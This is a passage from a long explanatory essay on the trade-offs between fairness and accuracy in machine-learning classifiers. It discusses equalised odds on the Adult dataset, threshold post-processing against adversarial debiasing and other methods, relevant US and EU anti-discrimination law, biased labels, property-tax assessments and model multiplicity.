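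Nobody knows the true probabilities for the Adult dataset, so Sharma and colleagues estimated them with a logistic regression. None of the methods they compared did better than the resulting limit. Their analysis covers equal opportunity and demographic parity but not equalised odds, so the limit doesn't apply directly to average odds difference.

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination*, estimate the limit that equalised odds places on accuracy. They call discrimination that comes from the data "aleatoric" and discrimination that comes from developing the model "epistemic". Their algorithm searches for the combination of group error rates with the highest accuracy, repeatedly ruling out combinations that no classifier could produce from the available features. The result is an upper bound on accuracy for each permitted gap in error rates between groups.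 The accuracy of any real classifier within that gap is a lower bound on the best achievable accuracy, so when the two bounds are close, little room for improvement remains.

On Adult, two leading fairness methods came close to the upper bound. Wang and colleagues conclude that developing more methods for standard datasets like this one has diminishing returns. Their result suggests that most of the accuracy those two methods lost was unavoidable with these features and labels. But they trained on the whole dataset and tested on samples from it, which removes the difficulty of predicting for new people. They also didn't test adversarial debiasing, so an adversarially trained model could be well below the upper bound.

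An accuracy limit set by the data can change when the data changes. Wang and colleagues deleted each feature in women's records with a probability of 10%, 50% or 70%, and in men's records with a probability of 10%, then filled the blanks with the most common value. The best achievable accuracy under equalised odds fell as women's records lost more information. Collecting better information about the harder-to-predict group should raise it.

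Hardt and colleagues prove a limit on how much an imperfect score can add to the loss. With the best possible score, choosing thresholds after training is enough to reach the most accurate classifier that satisfies equalised odds. With any other score, the extra error is at most 2.83 times the largest difference between its TPR or FPR and that of the best score, over all thresholds and both groups. This limit is reassuring only for very good scores, since a difference of one percentage point allows 2.8 points of extra error, more than the 1.5 points of accuracy that Zhang and colleagues' model lost.

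The published counts offer some evidence about where that loss came from. For men, adversarial training did much better than random overrides. It lowered their FPR to 7.0% and kept their TPR at 56.5%, whereas randomly withdrawing positive predictions would have left a TPR of 48.4% at the same FPR. Random overrides of the unmodified model can give women the same FPR and TPR that the debiased model gives men. Using the debiased model for men and the overridden model for women would therefore satisfy equalised odds exactly on the test set, with an accuracy of 84.4%, which is higher than the 83.6% calculated from decisions alone.

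For women, the adversarially trained model did slightly worse than switching randomly chosen negative predictions from the unmodified model to positive. It added 193 false positives but only 2 true positives, while random switching would have found about 11 high earners for the same number of false positives. The difference of nine women could be due to chance, and closing it would remove only 9 of the 249 extra errors. But a score that ranked women well would have found many more high earners than random switching, so some of the lost accuracy probably came from the trained model and not from equalised odds.

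## Whether other methods equalise error rates at lower cost

Zhang and colleagues' debiased model made 249 more errors than their unadjusted one. Any method that equalises error rates on this data would probably add some errors, and adversarial training may have added more. Separating these two sources of error requires comparing adversarial debiasing with other methods designed to equalise the same error rates.

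### Thresholds, constraints, penalties and weights

Post-processing with group-specific thresholds, as in the previous section, leaves the trained model alone. The main alternatives change how the model learns.

*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) makes equalised odds a constraint on training. Each group's TPR and FPR must match the overall TPR and FPR within a small tolerance. In every round, the method raises the penalties for the limits that the current classifiers break, then retrains an ordinary learning algorithm with those penalties added to the usual penalty for errors. If men's TPR is too high, predicting a high income for a high-earning man incurs a penalty. Once that penalty exceeds the one for misclassifying him, the method labels him a low earner for that round of training. The finished classifier makes each decision with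 a model drawn at random from those trained along the way.

This method resembles adversarial debiasing, since one side learns to predict while the other reacts to unfairness. But the penalties respond to gaps in decisions, so a model can't satisfy the constraint by equalising scores while its decisions stay unequal. Agarwal and colleagues also prove that their method comes close to the lowest training error that the chosen type of model can reach under the constraint. Zhang and colleagues have no such guarantee about accuracy.

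A direct penalty is simpler. It adds a measure of the gap to the training loss:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × |women's average score − men's average score|

In one version, *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* takes both averages over high earners only, which aims at equal opportunity. A second term for low earners would extend this to equalised odds. The paper's own penalty compares each group's whole distribution of scores instead of its average, so it would detect the disparity among the eight invented high earners described earlier, which the averages do not show.

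Reweighting changes how much each training record counts. *FairBalance* (2021) weights records so that positive and negative labels have equal total weight within each group. With the proportions in Adult's test set, a high-earning woman would count 8.2 times as much as a lower-earning woman, and a high-earning man 2.3 times as much as a lower-earning man. This removes the difference in base rates that otherwise makes a model more likely to predict a high income for men.

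The weights also change the decision thresholds. The best threshold for balanced accuracy is the overall base rate, and similarly, an ideal model trained on the weighted data uses each group's own base rate as its threshold. On Adult, the thresholds would be about 11% for women and 30% for men, provided the model can tell the sexes apart. A woman with a 20% chance of a high income would then get a positive prediction, which would be wrong four times out of five. *FairBalance* reports much better equalised odds on eight datasets, with little or no loss of performance, but on Adult the method would probably lower ordinary accuracy while raising balanced accuracy.

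### Comparing methods on equal terms

Cruz and Hardt (2023) argue in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* that two mistakes supported the long-held assumption that post-processing wastes accuracy because it is so simple. Papers compared fairness methods built on different underlying models, so a method could win because its model was better. They also required post-processing to equalise error rates exactly while allowing the other methods to leave a gap.

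Cruz and Hardt correct the first mistake by taking a model trained for fairness and choosing the group thresholds that maximise its accuracy, ignoring fairness. This step, which they call unprocessing, recovers the unconstrained classifier implicit in the model's scores, so every method can be compared from the same starting point. They correct the second mistake with a version of post-processing that finds the most accurate thresholds for any permitted gap.

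They combined four kinds of model with five fairness methods, including Agarwal and colleagues' constrained training. This made 20 combinations, counting the models without a fairness method. They trained 50 versions of each combination, with different settings, in each of 11 scenarios, for 11,000 models in all. Ten scenarios used the newer census tasks, with race as the protected attribute, and the last used a survey of medical spending.

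In each scenario, Cruz and Hardt unprocessed all 1,000 models, picked the most accurate one on validation data, and adjusted its thresholds to meet each permitted gap in error rates, in steps of 0.01. On the test data, this model was at least as accurate as all the others at every level of fairness, within the margin of error.

The result is strong evidence for thresholds, but Cruz and Hardt did not test adversarial debiasing or the original Adult data. In the scenarios with only two racial groups, the most accurate model already had error-rate gaps below 0.1 on four of the five census tasks, and below 0.01 on two, so there was little to correct. With four groups, the best underlying scores on three of the five tasks came from a model trained with a fairness method, although thresholds were still the best way to use those scores.

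Zhang and colleagues' counts show how much the second mistake can matter. Randomly overriding their unadjusted model's decisions, as in the previous section, equalises error rates exactly but adds 387 errors, 138 more than adversarial debiasing does. But adversarial debiasing left a TPR gap of 1.1 percentage points. If the overrides may also leave gaps of that size, they add 328 errors, 79 more than adversarial debiasing. With gaps of up to five points, they add 116 errors and accuracy is 85.3%, only 0.7 points below the unadjusted model's.

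Thresholds on the scores should reduce accuracy less than these random overrides do. So on this test set, bringing the logistic regression's gaps down to the adversary's level lowers accuracy by at most 2.0 points, compared with 1.5 points for the adversary. Zhang and colleagues did not publish their scores, so readers can't calculate whether thresholds would have lowered accuracy by less than 1.5 points.

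### When thresholds fail

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, prove that post-processing can do far worse than training for fairness. In their construction, half of all people have a positive label. Group membership predicts the label slightly better than the only other feature does. Suppose that group matches the label 90% of the time and the feature matches it 80% of the time, independently among people with the same label:

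| Group | Feature | Chance of a positive label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 97% |
| 1 | 0 | 69% |
| 0 | 1 | 31% |
| 0 | 0 | 3% |

The most accurate classifier predicts positive for everyone in group 1 and negative for everyone in group 0. It is right 90% of the time, but its TPR is 100% in group 1 and 0% in group 0. Someone who has only these decisions must ignore them to equalise the error rates, which lowers accuracy to 50%. Yet a classifier that follows the feature and ignores the group has equal error rates and an accuracy of 80%.

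Post-processing does not fail if the decision-maker has the probabilities in the table. A threshold of 80% for group 1 and 20% for group 0 gives positive predictions to exactly the people whose feature is 1, so post-processing finds the 80% solution. This agrees with Hardt and colleagues' earlier proof that thresholds are enough when the scores are the best possible.

Real scores may not be that good. In a second example, Woodworth and colleagues restrict the model to a few features. The model keeps group membership and drops the other feature, so everyone in a group gets the same score and no threshold can separate them. A model trained for fairness would have kept the useful feature. They conclude that learning itself has to take fairness into account, and they propose training under an approximate fairness constraint on half the data, then correcting the remaining gap on the other half.

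Cruz and Hardt accept these proofs but found no such failure among their 11,000 models. They suggest that methods such as gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, come close to the true probabilities on tables of features. This may not hold for images or text, which they did not test. For Adult, their explanation seems more relevant than Woodworth and colleagues' examples, because many features besides sex help predict income. But a weak model, such as a heavily restricted logistic regression, could discard information that a fair classifier needs.

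### Newer results on post-processing

In *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, Jiang and Dobriban (2025) first find the most accurate combination of TPRs and FPRs that the model's scores allow under the chosen fairness criteria. They then build a classifier that reaches those rates by mixing thresholds and random decisions. They can impose several criteria at once, which makes it possible to see how much further each one reduces accuracy.

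On the newer census income task with five racial groups, Jiang and Dobriban's neural network was initially 79% accurate. An existing post-processing method aimed only at equalised odds lowered accuracy to 78% and cut the largest TPR gap between groups from 0.24 to 0.06. When Jiang and Dobriban also required approximate demographic parity and equal precision, accuracy fell to 69%. An idealised method with access to the test labels did no better, so most of the ten-point loss came from combining the criteria. The one-point loss is a useful guide to how much accuracy is lost by enforcing equalised odds alone, but the method left larger gaps than Zhang and colleagues' adversary did, and the two were tested on different data.

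Post-processing also makes it easy to change the balance between fairness and accuracy later, because only the thresholds change. Sakata and Fukuchi try to improve on plain thresholds by first training the model to place people near the boundary of its fairest classifier. Relaxing the fairness requirement then recovers more accuracy. They summarise each method's range of trade-offs in one score, where higher is better. On Adult, their method scored 0.801 and plain thresholds scored 0.785, with standard deviations of about 0.04 over five runs. That difference is too small to show an advantage on Adult, and the comparison used demographic parity rather than equal error rates.

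Thresholds can also make matters worse. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, applied Fairlearn's threshold method in eight evaluations, from criminal justice to farm lending, using up to three kinds of model in each. The results for equalised odds depended heavily on the starting gap:

| Gap in error rates before post-processing | Cases | Gap narrowed | Gap widened |
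|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.2 | 14 | 12 | 2 |
| Below 0.1 | 7 | 3 | 4 |

No case fell between these ranges. Two of the eight evaluations used the same law-school data, so some evidence appears twice in the top row. The method narrowed the demographic parity gap in 9 of the 14 cases where the gap started above 0.2 and widened it in 3 of the 4 where it started below 0.05.

Some of the failures came from how Narla fitted and measured the thresholds. Random forests nearly memorised their training data, so thresholds chosen on the same data worked badly for new people. In an evaluation of school mathematics results, the demographic parity gap rose from 0.235 to 0.363 with those thresholds, but fell to 0.007 with thresholds chosen on separate data. Tiny groups distorted other results. Before post-processing, one model for COMPAS had an error-rate gap of 1.000, which fell to 0.296 when Narla left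 out groups with fewer than 30 people in the test data.

The accuracy losses in these tests are also hard to interpret, because the original models used ordinary thresholds, whereas Narla set Fairlearn's method to maximise balanced accuracy. In one lending evaluation with the demographic parity constraint, predicted defaults rose from under 4% of borrowers to about 40% in every income band, although only 20% of borrowers defaulted. Part of that rise would have happened without any fairness constraint.

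### Knowing the group at decision time

Group-specific thresholds have the practical drawback that the decision-maker must know each applicant's group. If group labels have been altered to protect privacy, ordinary post-processing on those labels does not guarantee equalised odds for the true groups, according to *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data* (2020). The paper adapts the procedure to correct for this.

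Adversarial debiasing, constrained training, penalties and reweighting need the protected attribute during training, but the finished model can work without it. This is the main reason to prefer them even if thresholds are more accurate. The original Adult experiment doesn't show how much accuracy a model loses by working without the attribute, however, because Zhang and colleagues' model takes sex as an input and so needs it at decision time, as thresholds do.

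*Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) objects that a model trained this way may still treat people differently by sex, only less openly. If other features reveal sex completely, a powerful enough model can infer it and apply the equivalent of separate thresholds for men and women. If they reveal it only partly, the model favours people who resemble the disadvantaged group, whether or not they belong to it.

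Lipton and colleagues invented an example in which an employer has always hired on work experience alone, and women have less experience and longer hair on average. They trained a model to equalise hiring rates without using sex as an input, by limiting the link between sex and the model's output. The resulting model favoured long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years' experience, whom the employer would previously have hired, and accepted some long-haired men with too little experience to have been hired before.

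They found a milder version in real applications to a master's programme in computer science, after artificially lowering women's admission rate in the training labels. The fairness method caused 43 students who would have been accepted to be rejected, including five women whose other features resembled those of male applicants. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective (2020)* adds that such a model can favour applicants to fields that women have historically chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over applicants to machine learning. A method meant to help women would then disadvantage those applying to male-dominated fields.

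Separate thresholds avoid this because they keep the ranking within each group. Lipton and colleagues prove that, if the true probabilities are known, separate thresholds are at least as accurate as any group-blind rule that accepts the same share of each group. This is because they accept the people in each group who are most likely to have a positive label, and any other choice replaces some of them with people who are less likely to have one.

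On Adult, their unadjusted model gave women positive predictions at 31% of men's rate. The ratio was 29% with the group-blind method and 53% with thresholds, at the same accuracy of 85%. These results concern demographic parity, and Lipton and colleagues did not test an adversary. But the objection applies to any adversarially trained model that works without the protected attribute, because it too can use only the other features. On Adult, the household feature would make the substitution easy.

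### What US and EU law allow

US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment covers decisions based on a protected characteristic, including intentional discrimination through proxies. Disparate impact covers neutral practices that harm a protected group without justification. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act prohibits both in employment. Since 1991 it has also forbidden employers to adjust scores on employment-related tests, or use different cut-offs, because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. If a hiring classifier counts as such a test, separate thresholds for women and men are illegal.

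Lenders face similar restrictions under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. It generally forbids them to consider an applicant's race or sex in any part of a credit transaction. It also forbids them to ask about either, with exceptions such as the monitoring of mortgage lending. A lender may therefore lack both the data to train an adversary and the right to use separate thresholds.

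The legal position of methods that use the attribute only in training is less settled. Lipton and colleagues compare these methods to designing a fair test in advance. The Supreme Court left room for such design in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), when it ruled that a city could not discard a promotion exam's results because of the racial makeup of those who passed. But Lipton and colleagues also argue that a model that reconstructs sex from other features should be no less suspect than one that uses sex directly, so leaving the attribute out of the finished model does not by itself make the model lawful.

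An executive order of April 2025 directed federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has since moved to remove disparate-impact liability from Regulation B. Private plaintiffs can still enforce Title VII's ban on disparate impact, and neither step relaxes the rules against disparate treatment. American organisations therefore now face less federal pressure to close gaps, but the same obstacles to closing them with separate thresholds.

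EU law regulates holding the data separately from using it to make decisions. The General Data Protection Regulation prohibits processing data about racial or ethnic origin, health and certain other matters unless an exception applies. Sex is not on the list. The AI Act of 2024 adds an exception for high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring and credit scoring. Their providers may process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards that include deleting the data afterwards. The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them and extending the exception to other AI systems.

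A law that allows bias correction does not automatically allow different thresholds for different groups. EU directives forbid less favourable treatment because of sex in employment and in access to goods and services, and in 2011 the Court of Justice struck down an exemption that let insurers charge women and men different premiums. Employers may take positive action for women, but in *Kalanke* (1995) the court rejected a rule that gave equally qualified women automatic priority for jobs where they were under-represented. A fixed lower threshold for every woman would probably meet the same objection.

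## When fairness and accuracy improve together

Every accuracy figure so far treats the recorded label as the truth. If the people or processes that produced the labels were biased against a group, a classifier that corrects the bias scores worse than one that copies it, even though its predictions may be closer to the truth.

### An employer with biased records

Suppose an employer has records of 1,000 men and 1,000 women who applied for a job. Half of each group were qualified. Everyone took a test, which 80% of qualified and 20% of unqualified applicants passed, whatever their sex. Managers then judged all the men correctly but recorded a random half of the qualified women as unqualified.

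Of the 500 women who passed the test, 400 were qualified, but the records show only 200 of them as qualified. The classifier that best fits the records therefore rejects every woman and accepts the men who passed. A fairer classifier accepts everyone who passed.

| | Accuracy on the records | Accuracy on true qualifications |
|---|---|---|
| Accept men who passed, reject all women | 77.5% | 65% |
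| Accept everyone who passed | 72.5% | 80% |
| Equalise error rates on the records | 67.5% | 75% |

Accepting everyone who passed seems to lose 5 points of accuracy but really gains 15.

The mislabelling distorts AOD as well. The classifier that accepts everyone who passed has a true TPR of 80% and a true FPR of 20% for both sexes, so its true AOD is 0. In the records, women's FPR appears to be 40%, because 200 of the 300 apparent false positives are qualified women. The AOD calculated from the records is therefore +0.10, as if the classifier favoured women.

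An employer who trusted that figure would make things worse. The most accurate way to equalise error rates on the records is to raise men's FPR to 40% too, by accepting 100 more unqualified men. This result (last row of the table) is still better than rejecting every woman, but it is 5 points less accurate than accepting everyone who passed.

Equal opportunity avoids this mistake. The women the managers recorded as qualified are a random half of all qualified women, so 80% of them passed the test, just like the men. The most accurate classifier with equal TPRs on the records accepts everyone who passed.

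### What the no-trade-off results assume

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, prove more generally that, under strong assumptions, training for equal opportunity on mislabelled data finds the classifier that is most accurate on the true labels. The best classifier must accept the same share of each group and be wrong equally often in both, with its errors spread at random, so the true base rates are equal. The mislabelling must also affect positive members of the disadvantaged group at random, and the amount of data must be unlimited.

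Noise and group size must also stay within limits. If the disadvantaged group makes up at most a third of the population and the best classifier errs less than a quarter of the time, equal opportunity works for any amount of mislabelling short of flipping every positive label.

If qualified women are missing from the data instead of mislabelled, equalised odds works as well as equal opportunity, under the same conditions, but demographic parity fails. For example, if half of all applicants are qualified and half of the qualified women are missing, a perfect classifier accepts half of the men in the data but only a third of the women, which violates demographic parity. Giving women's positive labels more weight corrects either bias alone, but it can fail when both are present.

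*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the equal opportunity result to any data distribution and any type of model. The extended result still requires the most accurate classifier on the unbiased data to be robust and already fair.

Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, used simulation to test whether fairness and accuracy can improve together, because nobody has unbiased labels for real datasets. They used artificial data and also COMPAS, treating its recorded labels as unbiased and adding bias to a copy. They trained classifiers on the biased labels and scored them against both the biased and unbiased labels, using the F1 score, which combines precision and TPR. They defined fairness as equal rates of positive prediction across groups. The fairer classifiers sometimes scored worse than ordinary ones on the biased labels,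 but they scored better on the unbiased labels, by a margin that grew with the amount of bias.

The result depends heavily on the set-up. Wick and his co-authors made the true labels independent of group, so those labels satisfied demographic parity. They acknowledge that this can look like begging the question, but reply that a random classifier is also fair, so fairness alone doesn't produce accuracy. Their test on COMPAS is more telling because it dropped the assumption and used data with unequal base rates. Enforcing fairness there lowered accuracy on the unbiased labels at first, and raised it only after they had added a good deal of label bias.

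When selection bias left too few positive examples from the protected group in the training data, two of the fair methods overcorrected and became unfair to the other group. Enforcing parity on a separate, unskewed sample of unlabelled data avoided this. *How to be fair?* (2024), which re-examines the experiments, finds that reweighting corrects selection bias but not label bias. Correcting biased data therefore requires knowing which bias it has.

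### Whether Adult's labels are biased

Suppose a man and a woman in Adult do the same job equally well, but he earns $55,000 and she earns $45,000. His label is positive and hers is negative, which is correct as a record of who earns more than $50,000. Her label is wrong if it is used as a proxy for job performance, because it reflects the pay gap. But it may well be right as a proxy for the ability to repay a loan, since she has less money to repay it.

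The label-bias argument can apply to Adult under one interpretation but not under another, and there is no real decision to settle which is appropriate. Unequal pay for equal work also doesn't explain the whole difference in base rates between men and women, since their hours and occupations differ too. Blum and Stangl assume equal true base rates, which would require nearly two thirds of the women in Adult who deserved a positive label to have a negative one.

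Zhang and colleagues' counts show how much label bias would cancel their loss of accuracy. Their debiased model made 249 more errors than the original, and gave 193 more false positives to women. For each of those 193 women who deserved a positive label, the debiased model was right and the original was wrong, so the difference shrinks by two errors. The models would be about equally accurate if 125 of the 193 women (65%) deserved a positive label and the men's labels were all correct. That is a large share, but the data don't rule it out.

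Equal error rates wouldn't remove the effect of unequal pay, because a classifier that predicted every income correctly would have an average odds difference of 0 and still reproduce the pay gap exactly.

### Better information about the worse-served group

The problem may lie in the features even when the labels are correct. In *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019) assume that the available features separate positive from negative labels less well for the unprivileged group. They also assume that half of each group has a positive label, and they focus on equal opportunity.

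In one example, exam scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Qualified people average 4 in both groups. Unqualified people average 0 in the privileged group and 1 in the unprivileged group, so the exam separates qualified from unqualified people less well in the unprivileged group. The most accurate pass marks are 2 for the privileged group and 2.5 for the unprivileged group, which give TPRs of 97.7% and 93.3%. Lowering the second pass mark to 2 equalises the TPRs, but accuracy for the unprivileged group falls from 93.3% to 90.9%.

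Dutta and her co-authors prove that there is always some "ideal" distribution of features for which the fair classifier is also the most accurate. In this example, it is one where unqualified members of the unprivileged group also average 0, so a pass mark of 2 is 97.7% accurate for both groups. They conclude that researchers should measure accuracy on ideal data. But their proof doesn't show that such a distribution describes any real population, and they note that it isn't unique. Sharma, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025), in *On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness*, add that the proof uses an approximate measure of separability, from which it is hard to derive a guarantee about TPR gaps.

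The result on collecting more data has more practical use. A new feature improves separability exactly when it provides information about the label that the existing features don't. The example adds a second test on which qualified members of the unprivileged group average 2 and unqualified members average 1. With both tests, the most accurate classifier for that group is right 94.3% of the time, and the one that matches the privileged group's TPR is right 92.7%. The second test makes the fair classifier more accurate and reduces the accuracy lost to fairness from 2.4 points to 1.6.

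### Property taxes

The largest test of whether better information improves both fairness and accuracy comes from American property taxes. County assessors estimate what each home would sell for, and owners pay tax in proportion to that estimate. An assessor who knows little about individual homes will guess too close to the average. If two homes are worth $100,000 and $300,000 and the assessor values both at $200,000, the owner of the cheaper home pays three times as much tax per dollar of value. Economists call a property tax regressive when it takes a larger share of the value of cheaper homes.

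Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026) used 26 million home sales from 2018 to 2023, covering 95% of US counties, in *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*. They built two models for each of 2,059 counties, one using three facts about each home and one using every available fact. Accuracy and regressivity both changed significantly in 908 counties, and both improved in 907 of them.

A second experiment started from the assessments that counties use. Adding public census data about each neighbourhood significantly changed both measures in 238 of 1,619 counties. Both improved in 229 of these, and the other 9 showed a trade-off. In most counties, at least one measure did not change significantly.

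Fairness and accuracy improve together partly because of how they are measured. Smith and colleagues show that, for one pair of measures, reducing squared error while average error stays the same also reduces regressivity, unless the spread of the assessments falls enough to cancel the benefit. No such formula links accuracy to AOD, and Smith and colleagues contrast their setting with classification under equalised odds. They also caution that trade-offs may be more common where assessors already use very good models.

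Making property assessments more accurate doesn't always make them fairer. In Cook County, Illinois, owners of the most expensive fifth of homes appealed their assessments at four times the rate of owners of the cheapest fifth. Successful appeals correct real errors, but mostly for expensive homes, so they can make assessments both more accurate and more regressive.

Like Adult's income label, the sale price can be recorded correctly and still reflect discrimination. Smith and colleagues cite evidence that appraisers value homes in majority-Black neighbourhoods up to 23% lower than comparable homes elsewhere. They argue that matching the sale price would still be fairer than the current system, because it would lower those neighbourhoods' taxes, which are now too high.

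### Public programmes with limited places

Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, studied four problems closer to the classification tasks in earlier sections. Three came from work with governments: choosing 500 people in a Kansas county for mental health outreach before they returned to jail, choosing apartment buildings in San Jose for safety inspections, and choosing 10,000 students in El Salvador at risk of dropping out. The fourth used public data on school crowdfunding.

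Without adjustment, one group's TPR was higher than the other's in every problem, by 50% in the jail programme and by as much as 250% for the students. Rodolfa and his co-authors used one period's data to choose group-specific thresholds that equalised TPRs without changing the number of places, then tested them on a later period. The thresholds substantially narrowed the gaps, and precision changed by no more than one percentage point in any of the four problems.

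They suggest that the fixed number of places explains much of this. When a programme can take only the highest-scoring people, those just below the cut-off are nearly as likely to need help as those just above it. If the people who lose a place have a 40% chance of needing it and their replacements have a 39% chance, exchanging 100 of 500 places would mean one fewer correct choice on average, lowering precision by 0.2 points. They expect larger losses where places are plentiful or where the features predict much less well for one group.

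These results are good evidence that real programmes can achieve equal opportunity with little loss of accuracy. They are weaker evidence about AOD, because Rodolfa and colleagues did not try to equalise FPRs.

### Choosing among equally accurate models

A developer can often train many models that are about equally accurate but make different predictions. Researchers call this model multiplicity, and *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) notes that such models may also differ in fairness. If they do, the developer can pick the fairest with little or no loss of accuracy.

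In an American disparate-impact case, a plaintiff can win by showing that another practice would have met the defendant's needs equally well with less disparity. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that, because of multiplicity, such an alternative almost always exists unless the defendant happened to choose the least discriminatory model.

In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) tried the search on Adult. They retrained each type of model many times, changing only the random seed or the sample of training records. From up to 100 versions, they picked the one with the smallest gap in positive predictions on one set of people, then tested that version on another set. They defined utility as TPR minus a multiple of FPR. The changes below compare the chosen model with the average of the candidates.

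| Model | What varied | Change in gap | Change in utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Training sample | −4.5 points | −0.011 (not significant) |
| Logistic regression | Training sample | −1.7 points | −0.019 |
| Random forest | Random seed | −0.6 points | +0.013 |
| Random forest | Training sample | −1.0 points | +0.012 |

The random forests gained utility and became slightly fairer. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues' unadjusted model had a 17.2-point gap in positive predictions, so an improvement of one or two points would leave most of that gap. The logistic regression lost utility. On a much smaller German credit dataset, the search produced no significant change in either measure.

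Laufer and colleagues searched only among near-copies of one model, so a wider search might do better. But Rodolfa and colleagues tried many model types and settings for the jail programme, and every unadjusted model had a significant TPR gap, so picking the fairest one would not have been enough. Adjusting the thresholds was enough in that case.

Picking the fairest model doesn't determine who gets which prediction. For a COMPAS dataset, *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) took the models within 1% of the best accuracy, kept those within 1% of the smallest accuracy gap between African-Americans and others, and still had 102 models.

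Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, object that choosing among equally accurate models only moves the arbitrariness into the choice. They instead combine many models and make no prediction about a person when the models disagree too much. This raised accuracy, and they report that most of the standard benchmarks were then close to fair without any fairness method. Some of the unfairness researchers measure on benchmarks may therefore be instability. But somebody still has to decide about the people who get no prediction, and those decisions may be unfair too.

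### Whether anyone can check

The claim that a fairness constraint corrects biased labels is hard to test, because testing it requires the true labels. The employer's records show 500 qualified men and 250 qualified women, and they would look the same if the managers had judged everyone correctly. In that case, accepting everyone who passed would lower true accuracy from 77.5% to 72.5%. The records can't show whether the managers were biased, so whether the constraint appears to help or harm depends on what the employer believes about them.

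Waiting for outcomes often doesn't help. Laufer and colleagues point out that a lender may need years to learn whether a loan will be repaid, and never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. The COMPAS data has a similar gap, because its labels cover only two years and count anyone who was not caught as not having reoffended.

This is a particular problem for AOD because both of its terms depend on the labels. Bargh and colleagues warn that equalised odds needs reliable true outcomes, which are not always available. Sharma, Bhattacharyya and colleagues add that a model trained to be fair on biased data may be unfair on unbiased data, and that audits using biased data can mislead. Both problems occur in the example of the invented employer, where equalising error rates on its records gave unqualified men twice the acceptance rate of unqualified women, while the AOD calculated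 from those records was exactly zero.

An organisation can sometimes collect better evidence. The employer could ask new assessors to judge a sample of old applications without knowing the applicants' sex, and a lender could approve a small random sample of people it would normally refuse. The Adult dataset has no equivalent, because it records what people earned in 1994 but contains no separate measure of how well they did their jobs.
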